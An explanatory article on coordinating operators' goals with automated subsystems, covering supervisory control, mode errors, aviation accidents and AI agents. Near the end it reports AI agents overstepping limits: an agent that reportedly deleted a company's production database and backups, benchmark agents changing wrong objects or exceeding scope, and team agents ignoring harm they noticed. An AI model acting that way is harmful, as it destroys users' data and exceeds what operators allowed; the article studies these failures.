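# Coordinating an operator's goals with those of automated subsystems in human-machine teams

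## Operators, automated subsystems and their goals

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of work that people and machines do together. Much of it concerns situations in which a person hands part of a job to a machine but stays responsible for the result. The person has to keep the machine's goals in line with their own, even as both change. In a hypothetical example, a technician at a waterworks sets an automatic controller to keep a storage tank 80 per cent full, then leaves. Later, a colleague reports a crack halfway up the tank wall. The technician now wants the water at 40 per cent, well below the crack, and opens a drain valve. When the level starts to fall, the controller starts a second pump and then a third, replacing the water as it drains and keeping the tank at 80 per cent.

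Every component in this story works, and opening a drain is a sensible way to empty a tank, but the controller is still holding a level that the technician stopped wanting some minutes ago. The technician is the operator, the person who directs or supervises the machine and is responsible for the outcome. The controller is an automated subsystem, a machine component that carries out part of the job without step-by-step control. Automated subsystems range from autopilots to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and take actions from instructions in ordinary language. The difference between what the operator now wants (40 per cent) and what the subsystem is working towards (80 per cent) is a goal mismatch. It arose because the technician's goal changed while the controller's setting, which was right at midnight, stayed the same.

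Engineers call this supervisory control. A person sets goals and monitors while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. The Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council, which held a workshop on it in 1983 under Thomas Sheridan, traced the name to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the committee's strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It reads sensors, acts on the environment and responds to new information with at most a blanket authorisation, as the waterworks controller does. A broader definition also includes a computer that expands a command into detailed actions without checking their results as it goes. The committee noted that the two can look alike to the operator, because the operator sees and acts only through the computer.

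The operator works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning something for the next plan. Planning includes setting subgoals, and the committee concluded that a supervisory control system cannot be completely closed because the person in charge must remain able to set these subgoals. Goals therefore keep entering the system from outside, and somebody has to keep them up to date.

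### What a machine's goal is

A subsystem's goal is the state or outcome that its logic, settings or training make it work towards. The term does not imply that the subsystem has intentions. Some subsystems' goals are much easier to identify than others.

An autopilot's altitude-hold function has a very simple goal, a stored target altitude *h\**, so anyone who can read *h\** knows the goal. The function adjusts the aircraft's pitch to shrink the error *e* = *h\** − *h*, where *h* is the measured altitude.

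A route planner searches for the route *r* between two places that minimizes *C*(*r*) = Σ *c*(*s*), where *s* runs over the stretches of road in the route and *c*(*s*) might be the minutes a stretch takes plus some weight times the toll. The screen shows the destination but usually not the weights. A driver delivering a wedding cake wants smooth roads, but that is not part of the planner's goal if *c* has no term for potholes.

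An AI agent's goal depends on the operator's request, any standing instructions from the developer, the material the agent reads while working, and the dispositions it acquired in training. An operator who writes "clear my Friday" may want the meetings moved to another day, but deleting them also fits the wording. No stored number or formula specifies the agent's goal, so people have to infer it from what the agent does in this case and similar ones, and they can be wrong.

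The operator's purpose, the instruction and the target can differ. The purpose is what the person wants, such as an intact tank or a cake in one piece. The instruction is what the person entered. The target is what the subsystem pursues after interpreting the instruction, and it counts as the machine's goal. In the waterworks example, the target matches the instruction exactly, but the purpose has changed. In the cake example, the instruction never fully expressed the purpose. A target can also differ from the instruction, most simply when a machine can interpret the same input in more than one way.

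### Modes and surprises

A mode is a machine state that determines which goal is active and how the machine interprets inputs. Suppose the waterworks controller has a level mode and a flow mode that share a keypad. Entering 40 sets the target water level to 40 per cent of the tank in level mode, but sets the flow into the tank to 40 litres a second in flow mode. A technician who types 40 to lower the water while the controller is in flow mode has made a mode error. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines this as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. The paper attributes the error both to a user who has lost track of the mode and to a machine in which the same keystrokes mean different things.

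The controller may have switched to flow mode automatically, without the technician touching the mode switch, perhaps because the level sensor gave an implausible reading an hour earlier. That would be an indirect mode change, one that the machine makes without an immediately preceding command.

An operator may eventually experience an automation surprise, in which the machine does something unexpected or fails to do something expected. Pilots described such surprises to Woods and Sarter with questions such as "How did I get into this mode?" A mismatch begins when the machine's goal diverges from the operator's, but it causes a surprise only once someone notices it. In the cockpit studies, crews mostly noticed mismatches from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through an altitude where they expected it to level off. Some mismatches never surprise anyone because they have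 no consequences. A machine can also surprise an operator without a mismatch, by pursuing the operator's goal in a way the operator has not seen before.

### Who does what

Research on people and automation began with the division of labour between them, which the field calls function allocation, rather than with coordination. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) were ten psychologists whom American aviation authorities had engaged to plan research for future air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, they compared what people and equipment each did better to decide which jobs should go to controllers and pilots and which to equipment.

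| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
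| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

The 1951 group qualified its list more than the list's reputation suggests. They wrote that they could not foresee what engineers would build, and they named costs, training and the upkeep of skills as further considerations. They also preferred having machines monitor people to having people monitor machines. They argued that people grow bored and inattentive in long quiet stretches, and that a person who has to take over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic in the minutes before it. As supervisory control later spread, it gave operators much of the monitoring work that the group thought people did badly.

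Later readers took the list more literally, as a rule for automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. It was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and drew many objections, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects. The list is static, while a job can pass back and forth between person and machine within a minute. It also leaves out fatigue, motivation and the organisation around the work. In 1963, one critic objected to the comparison itself, arguing that the more fully engineers describe a person in machine terms, the more replaceable the person looks, so the method ends by designing people out. Fitts came to accept some of these criticisms, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

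Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, went further and rejected the whole procedure. Allocation by list assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argue that automation does change the work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would replace "who does what" with "How do we make them get along together?" In the waterworks example, the Fitts list would have the controller hold the level steady and the technician make the judgement about a cracked wall, which is surely the right split. The tank still stays full, because the split creates a new job that the list assigns to neither of them, which is telling the controller that the judgement has changed.

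De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a descriptive theory of which functions engineers actually automate, and by that standard they find it simple, general and mostly accurate. They expected improvisation, induction and pattern perception to remain human tasks in highly automated systems, but AI agents now do a good deal of all three. Their objection to the critics, that theories of human-machine cooperation seldom help engineers decide whether to automate a given function, has held up better. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reports a more modest use for allocation methods, drawn from a 2019 review, in which designers lay out several possible divisions of the work and compare their trade-offs.

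### Coordination as a third diagnosis

Accidents involving automated aircraft used to have two competing explanations. Designers told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically. The opposing camp blamed over-automation, meaning that too much had been handed to machines. Woods and Sarter proposed a third explanation, that coordination between the operators and the automation had broken down. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman for the lesson that such accidents are failures of coordination between people and technology. Norman had argued in 1990 that the trouble with automation lay in poor feedback and interaction rather than the amount of automation.

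They describe their evidence, which came from conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and full-mission simulator studies, as a funnel. At the wide end, they directly observed crews having problems with the automation in simulators. The same problems occurred occasionally in daily flying, mostly without harm. At the narrow end, these problems contributed significantly to a few accidents and near misses. They report similar patterns among physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care. They treat the familiar statistic that human performance contributes to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps as a reason to examine what shapes that performance, and they see nothing to gain from moving the blame from the pilot to the designer.

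This work has led to the claim that coordination, more than human error or machine failure, is the main difficulty of human-machine teaming. Woods and Sarter are more careful, calling coordination breakdowns an important path to disaster and voicing a concern, without offering a measurement, that such accidents make up a significant part of the remaining risk in aviation. They also hold that every accident has several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone, which is hard to reconcile with calling any one of them the main difficulty (rival accounts emphasize this objection more). Coordination can also break down when the crew and the automation share a goal. In one of their examples, an autopilot silently compensates for ice on the wings until it reaches the limit of its authority, and the crew takes over late and unprepared. Both had the same goal throughout, but the crew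 had no sign of how much the autopilot was compensating.

The vocabulary has since shifted from operators and tools towards teams. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, adopts a definition of the human-autonomy team in which people and automated systems depend on one another and must coordinate to complete the task. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for collaborative skills rises with the machine's intelligence, which they admit sounds backwards. One reason is that a more capable machine gets larger jobs and more discretion, so it has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. It is less clear how far the wider field agrees that coordination is a priority. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) sorted 17 studies into five themes, placing four under integration and coordination and seven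 under design frameworks. These counts reflect what researchers write about and are weak evidence of what goes wrong.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability is how easily an operator can tell from the available data what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability is how easily an operator can redirect the machine without taking over the whole task. Related work such as *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* adds requirements from human teamwork, including common ground (the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and keep repairing) and a Basic Compact (an agreement to keep working together).

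Observability requires more than the presence of data. If the controller's target of 80 per cent is on the fourth page of a menu, the technician responding to water on the floor at night has the data but very little observability. A large display reading "holding 80%, three pumps running" would help at once. The display would show the technician what is wrong, but if the only way to change the target is to switch the controller off, the technician would still have to run the pumps by hand for the rest of the night.

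## Why handing over a task creates coordination work

The waterworks controller saves the technician from watching a water level all night, but somebody has to set it, check it and keep it up to date. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) compare such help to a five-year-old helping with the dishes. The adult washes fewer plates but has to supervise the child, and may end up working just as hard.

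### What automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, nearly two decades before Dekker and Woods, that automation changes an operator's task rather than just removing part of it. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to replace them with automation. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary set that nobody has thought about supporting. They also have to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

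The easy tasks that disappear had helped the operator keep track of the process and stay in practice. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such time to prepare and, if takeovers are rare, is also out of practice.

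A computer's help can make performance worse. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, it did so because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In a related experiment, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but they performed better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much else to do. Bainbridge took this to mean that computer help is most useful when workload is high.

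Christoffersen and Woods add that many human-machine systems perform adequately only because people adapt to machines that communicate and cooperate poorly. Woods and Sarter heard examples of this from airline pilots and training managers. Crews learned recipes for awkward situations, companies restricted the use of some automated features, and one comment from training was that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". A list of what the machine does leaves out this effort, so a buyer who compares the machine with the person it replaces will probably underestimate that effort.

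### From instruction to repair

Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI agent to move all the clinic's appointments to a new booking system. The manager first has to state the goal. If the manager were doing the job by hand, the question of how to handle duplicate entries could wait until one turned up, but delegating the job means either foreseeing the question or letting the agent decide. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), language models often make decisions that their instructions leave open, and those decisions can change with the model or the wording of the prompt. The paper cites studies of AI-generated charts in which models made consequential choices that users didn't notice.

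The manager also has to predict what the agent will do with the instruction, and what a human colleague would do is a poor guide. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots programmed an approach to runway 24L, including altitude limits along the way. Air traffic control then moved them to runway 24R. The altitude limits still applied, and a human copilot would have kept them, but the software deleted them as soon as the pilot programmed the new runway. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who noticed at some point, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

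The operator must also monitor the automation, which Bainbridge thought close to impossible for two reasons. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her point about speed applies to AI agents that write software. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that such agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a concentrating person reads 20 to 40. On these figures, reading the code takes 3.5 to 10 times as long as generating it.

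If the clinic manager decides halfway through that cancelled appointments matter after all, the agent has to change course, and the records it has already moved need to be processed again. Klein and colleagues use the term "redirection overhead" for the effort spent in the wrong direction between the new decision and the change of course. Woods and Sarter add that if the only remedy is to switch the machine off, the operator loses its help while the situation is getting worse.

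Finally, when something goes wrong, the manager has to find out why. The request may have been vague, the agent may have misinterpreted a clear request, or the new booking system may have rejected some entries. Klein and colleagues call this diagnosis overhead, and it grows with the number of components involved. The manager then has to correct any misunderstanding as well as the errors it caused. A manager who corrects forty wrong entries by hand but doesn't change the instruction will probably find the same mistake in the next batch.

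Klein and colleagues also count the time one party spends waiting for another (synchronization overhead) and the effort of handing work over (communication overhead). This overhead limits how finely a team can usefully divide a job. Four runners typically share a 400-metre relay, and a team of 24 would lose more time passing the baton than it gained from using fresher runners.

### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

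People who work together also have to coordinate, and they usually do it without much thought. To explain how, Klein and colleagues extended the linguist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to other kinds of joint activity. They count an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then staple the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly.

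The intention takes the form of a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and do the coordination work required. The parties also commit to aligning their goals to some degree, which typically means that someone relaxes a short-term goal of their own so that a longer-term one can succeed. The longer-term goal need not be shared. For example, drivers on a motorway cooperate so that each gets home safely.

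Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with a two-car convoy, simplified from Cohen and Levesque (1991). Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home. Bob could follow her car, but he would lose her if she sped through traffic or ran red lights, so she needs to know that he is there and agree to lead him. Once she agrees, she slows down, stops weaving through traffic and passes up a shortcut that would be hard to follow.

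A two-car convoy can break up if the drivers never confirm the arrangement with each other. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her, and Bob isn't sure she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drop out, and she then circles back to look for him. Or he may take one wrong turn, and she may conclude that he now knows the way and leave him. Under the Basic Compact, either driver may leave the convoy, but only after telling the other.

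The parties also have to be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need common ground. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have a teammate reach back for the baton. It draws on what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and what they can see of the current situation. According to Klein and colleagues, the parties have to repair it continually because they keep seeing and interpreting different things. In what they call the fundamental common ground breakdown, one person wrongly assumes that another knows something, and the other's failure to ask seems to confirm it.

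The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc developed a less demanding definition of cooperation. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* gives a version in which two agents cooperate if each strives towards goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to detect and deal with the interference. They don't need a shared goal or a compact. The waterworks controller still doesn't meet this definition, because only the technician can find out that the drain and the pumps are working against each other.

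### Duties that machines leave to people

In 2004, Klein, Woods and three colleagues published ten challenges for designers based on this analysis. Each involves something a good human teammate does, and machines of the time did most of these things badly.

| Duty | Where machines of 2004 fell short |
|---|---|
| Enter a Basic Compact and give notice before leaving it | Software agents could report failures to one another, but none could enter fully into a compact with people |
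| Model what partners intend and are doing | Devices had little information about the operator's knowledge or goals |
| Be predictable | The more a machine adapted, the harder it became to predict |
| Accept direction | Complex agents were hard to redirect |
| Make status and intentions obvious | Flight management systems left pilots wondering what would happen next |
| Interpret partners' signals | Few agents could make anything of a pause or a quickening pace |
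| Negotiate goals | Many agents could not readily represent or change their own goals |
| Plan collaboratively | Planning software took in goals and returned a supposedly complete plan |
| Help manage attention | Alarms with fixed thresholds went off too early or too late |
| Keep coordination costs down | Operators had to adapt to the machine's needs |

The operator has to make up for whatever the machine does not do. For this reason, some researchers thought it misleading to compare people and machines working together to a team. Klein and colleagues report that William Clancey preferred to call such machines assistants, because he thought true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a partner have a project of its own. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with this view, but kept the language of teamwork because it might help designers avoid coordination surprises.

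Parts of the table are out of date. Klein and colleagues gave the example of a traveller who wants the least confusing route. No route service could supply this in 2004, because it depends on what the traveller already knows. An AI agent can now ask which landmarks the traveller would recognize. AI agents also accept new instructions in ordinary language halfway through a task, so they do much better on direction and negotiation. They have made less progress on attention and cost. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that keep working at a constant pace unless the user interrupts, and identifies their inability to ask for help at the right moment as a key limitation. Other agents ask many questions. One developer told Long and colleagues that running five or six coding agents meant "pretty much always answering questions from the machine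 or trying to redirect".

### Why the work arrives at the worst time

Coordination work also tends to concentrate in busy periods. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, by which the demand for monitoring, attention and communication rises as problems in the process grow and events speed up. That demand includes communicating with the machine, so if the machine takes effort to use, most of the effort falls when the operator has the least to spare. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener called automation clumsy if it saves work in quiet periods, when the operator could have managed alone, and adds work in busy ones.

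The runway change is a good example. Programming the first approach took the pilot little effort because there was time to do it. The change came after the pilot had entered the whole clearance, so the pilot had to make new entries and check what the software had done with the old ones. Pilots who spoke to Woods and Sarter complained, "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." People are often better at timing interruptions. Klein and colleagues describe flight controllers at Johnson Space Center who, before raising a less urgent matter with a colleague, listened to that person's voice channel to judge how busy they were.

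This is compatible with the finding that an autopilot helps most in a busy cockpit, provided the automation, once set, needs nothing more from the operator while things are busy. An autopilot that holds a heading through an engine problem adds no work, but one that needs reprogramming during a descent adds a lot. In an experiment Bainbridge cites, pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it. They reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. She also quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This would be expected if supervising the computer had become too much extra work, but it could also reflect distrust.

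### When delegation pays

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, brings these costs together. Let *S* be the minutes an operator spends specifying a task, *M* the minutes spent monitoring it, *p* the probability that the result needs repair, *R* the minutes a repair takes, and *T* the minutes the operator would need to do the whole job alone. On average, delegation saves time when

*S* + *M* + *pR* < *T*

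If *S* = 5, *M* = 5, *R* = 40 and *T* = 30, all in minutes, the left side is 10 + 40*p*. This reaches 30 when *p* = 0.5, so delegation saves time as long as the machine fails less than half the time. With a failure rate of one in five, the job takes the operator 18 minutes on average, a saving of 12. A repair can take longer than the original job because the operator may need ten minutes to find and undo the damage, then thirty to do the job properly.

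The quantities depend on one another. An operator who stops monitoring reduces *M* to zero but will find mistakes later, when they have spread. If that doubles *R* to 80 minutes, the condition becomes 5 + 80*p* < 30, and delegation saves time only when *p* is below about 0.31. Spending longer on the instructions may be worthwhile if it lowers *p* enough. The condition also uses averages, which can obscure rare disasters. A 1 per cent chance of a 2,000-minute repair and a 50 per cent chance of a 40-minute one each add 20 minutes to the left side, but few operators would consider them equally acceptable.

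Handing over a task can save little time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that users of an assistant called CowPilot gave a neutral average rating, 4.05, when asked whether they had finished faster with it than without it. They spent less than half a minute intervening, and the agent's slow steps took up most of the time. A revised version, which interrupted users only when needed and did not need continuous monitoring, scored 5.25 and left users more satisfied.

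Operators care about more than time. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their skill, including their confidence that they could take over if necessary.

### One operator, several agents

An operator who has to wait for one agent can use the time to run another. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can run at once. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood related this number to how long a robot stays active and how long the user's interactions with it take. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drones, describes a version based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance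 drops below a chosen threshold, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring performance back up.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent can run unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's attention. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other agents before the first one needs help again. If each interaction also includes a minute of waiting, perhaps because the agent is slow to reply, the fan-out drops to 12/4 + 1 = 4.

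Operators tend to manage fewer robots than fan-out models predict. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can cope alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets worse. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reviews earlier drone studies that also suggest operators can manage only a few vehicles. Performance in a tracking task improved with two vehicles, but operators found three or more hard to manage. In a simulation with four, workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and the mission suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate. Rebensky and colleagues want researchers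 to focus less on how many agents a person can manage and more on how people and agents can work together.

The formula also assumes that the agents' tasks are independent and that switching between them takes no time or effort. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers experienced at running coding agents in parallel, and neither assumption held for them. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most that any of them had run in an ordinary setup was eight, although one had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers put considerable effort into dividing the work so that the agents would not interfere with one another. They still overlooked agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and forgot which session was doing what.

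Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard, and had 16 developers do matched coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak and reported less effort in keeping track. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The tool may also have helped less with control because the dashboard shows which agent needs attention, but developers still have to look closely at that agent's code to correct it.

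Most seriously, the formula omits conflict between the agents' goals. One coding agent may be assigned to delete unused code while another is building a feature that will call it. Both can succeed at their own tasks and still break the program. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows faster than the number of agents, from 10 pairs among five agents to 45 among ten.

Agents can fail in a similar way even when they share the same overall goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a managing agent divide a job among eight coding agents. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost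 $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the program could not meet both goals.

The teams' programs did worse on safety than those of a single agent running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases they caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. Across the study's tasks as a whole, the gap did not widen with capability. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own modules, even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent authorized to change any part of the program.

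A team of agents can need more of the operator's attention than a single agent would, even if the operator deals only with the managing agent. The specification and the safety lead show that agents can take over some of the coordination, but they cannot make the two goals compatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and a budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for at most 14, so the operator still has to decide which goal should take priority.

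## How the operator's and the machine's goals come apart

An operator's goals and a subsystem's goals can diverge in several ways. The machine may interpret an instruction in the wrong mode, or later switch to another goal by its own logic. It may have no goal for something the operator assumes it is handling. The operator may change plans without telling the machine, or may never have stated a limit that seemed obvious. An AI agent may also fail to retain a limit that the operator did state. These causes often combine, and even a long investigation can't always settle which one led to an accident.

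### An instruction in the wrong mode

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had begun its descent at the right place, but it was losing 3,300 feet a minute, and the crew did not correct the descent rate.

The A320's autopilot has a flight path angle mode, which holds a descent angle in degrees, and a vertical speed mode, which holds a descent rate in feet per minute. Pilots set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain of the flight in the case study had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees.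 If he dialled in those digits with vertical speed mode active, the autopilot would have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) compares this with a correct rate of about 800 feet a minute, which assumes a normal approach speed. The aircraft was still flying faster than that. Its path sloped down at about 11 degrees at the end, which implies a ground speed of

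3,300 / tan 11° ≈ 17,000 feet a minute, or about 168 knots.

A 3.3-degree descent at that speed needs

17,000 × tan 3.3° ≈ 980 feet a minute.

The crew should therefore have expected to descend at a little under 1,000 feet a minute. They were descending more than three times as fast, and hit the mountain about a minute after starting down.

The commission found that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode throughout the descent, and that the control surfaces were responding correctly to a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. It could not establish with certainty where the command came from, but it rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed that angle mode was active because he had either forgotten to switch to it or mistakenly pressed the button that changes the altitude units. He may have put off switching because the angle mode button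 also changes how the autopilot steers, and the controller was still giving the crew headings to follow. In the other, he knew that vertical speed mode was active and dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about its units.

The commission also considered a fault in the control panel, but thought it unlikely. Airlines had reported one case of a panel corrupting the selected value in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of mode error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 hours. Both figures are rough, and the commission warned that reporting systems always underestimate how often such events happen.

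Only the first explanation is a mode error in the strict sense, because in the second the captain knew which mode he was in. In both, the autopilot treated a number that was correct in the briefing as a different quantity. The FAA calls the crew's error "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's wording. The display now shows a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300".

### A speed that nothing was holding

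On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no malfunction in the autothrottle, the subsystem that adjusts engine thrust. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle was controlling the aircraft's speed, but it had stopped doing so more than a minute before the impact.

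1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the correct path. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change. In this mode the autopilot flies to the altitude in the selection window and holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle supplies the thrust for a climb or a descent.
2. The window contained 3,000 feet, the altitude the crew would need if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already lower than that, so it began to climb.
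3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. The movement of the levers switched the autothrottle to hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.
5. The pilot lowered the nose to get back to the correct path. At 500 feet the speed had fallen to 137 knots, which was the right speed for the approach, but the engines were still at idle and the speed kept falling.
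6. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

This sequence contains two separate mismatches. In step 4, the autothrottle's goal changed through an indirect mode change. The pilot moved the levers to reduce thrust, which also triggered hold mode as a side effect. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

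After the change, the crew's selected speed was still 137 knots, but no subsystem was maintaining it. In flight level change, the autopilot holds the speed, but the pilot had disconnected it and was controlling the nose himself to correct the path. The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle to keep the speed from falling too far. The autothrottle had a protective function that could engage it automatically at low speed, but this function did not work in hold mode.

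A small change in procedure would have removed the mismatch between the crew's goal and the autothrottle's. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance, and the crew had switched off only one of the two. With both off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

The board's finding of probable cause lists the crew's poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of the speed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It counted the automation's complexity, and the inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, only as contributing factors. Each subsystem's rule makes some sense on its own. Hold mode, for example, lets a pilot set the thrust by hand without a motor pushing back. But a pilot had to combine the states of the autopilot, the autothrottle and both flight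 directors to see that nothing was holding the speed.

### When the operator's plan changes

The recordings from the Air Inter flight show a real but milder version of the cracked tank problem. Before take-off, the crew programmed the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route, for an approach to runway 23. They changed it to runway 05 after hearing which runway was in use, then back to 23 when the captain decided on a different kind of approach. The controller warned that this approach would mean a delay, so the captain chose runway 05. Judging by the Commission of Investigation's timeline, the computer stayed set to runway 23 for about a minute after that decision, until the captain found time to change it.

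The delay did no harm, probably because the autopilot was by then following headings the captain dialled in himself rather than the stored route. Many such mismatches must begin and end every day without consequence. They become dangerous when the subsystem is acting on the old goal and the operator is too busy to replace it.

An operator may also do something that feels like instructing the machine but that the machine doesn't treat as an instruction. When the waterworks technician opened the drain, the controller detected only a falling water level. In 1994, the crew of China Airlines flight 140 pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot was still set to climb.

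### Limits that nobody stated

A request in ordinary language leaves far more unspecified than a knob setting does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident earlier that year at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An AI agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The user meant the work to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced this. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups.

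Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark based on 69 maintenance jobs, to test how agents behave when instructions are incomplete. The jobs include deleting old branches of a program's code and undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether the work affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. The files, tools and correct action stay the same. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the intended object, a different one, or more than the job required.

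The benchmark covered five combinations of model and agent software, all running without permission prompts. Depending on the combination, the agents went beyond the intended object or scope in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, and in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they took some action. These totals depend heavily on the mix of instructions, three-quarters of which did not fully specify the object. The models also included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

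Agents that acted changed the wrong object in 9.6 per cent of runs when the instruction named a unique object, and in 75.1 per cent when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Vague wording about the action mattered less, because an agent could often work out the action if the object was clear. The possible harm made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones.

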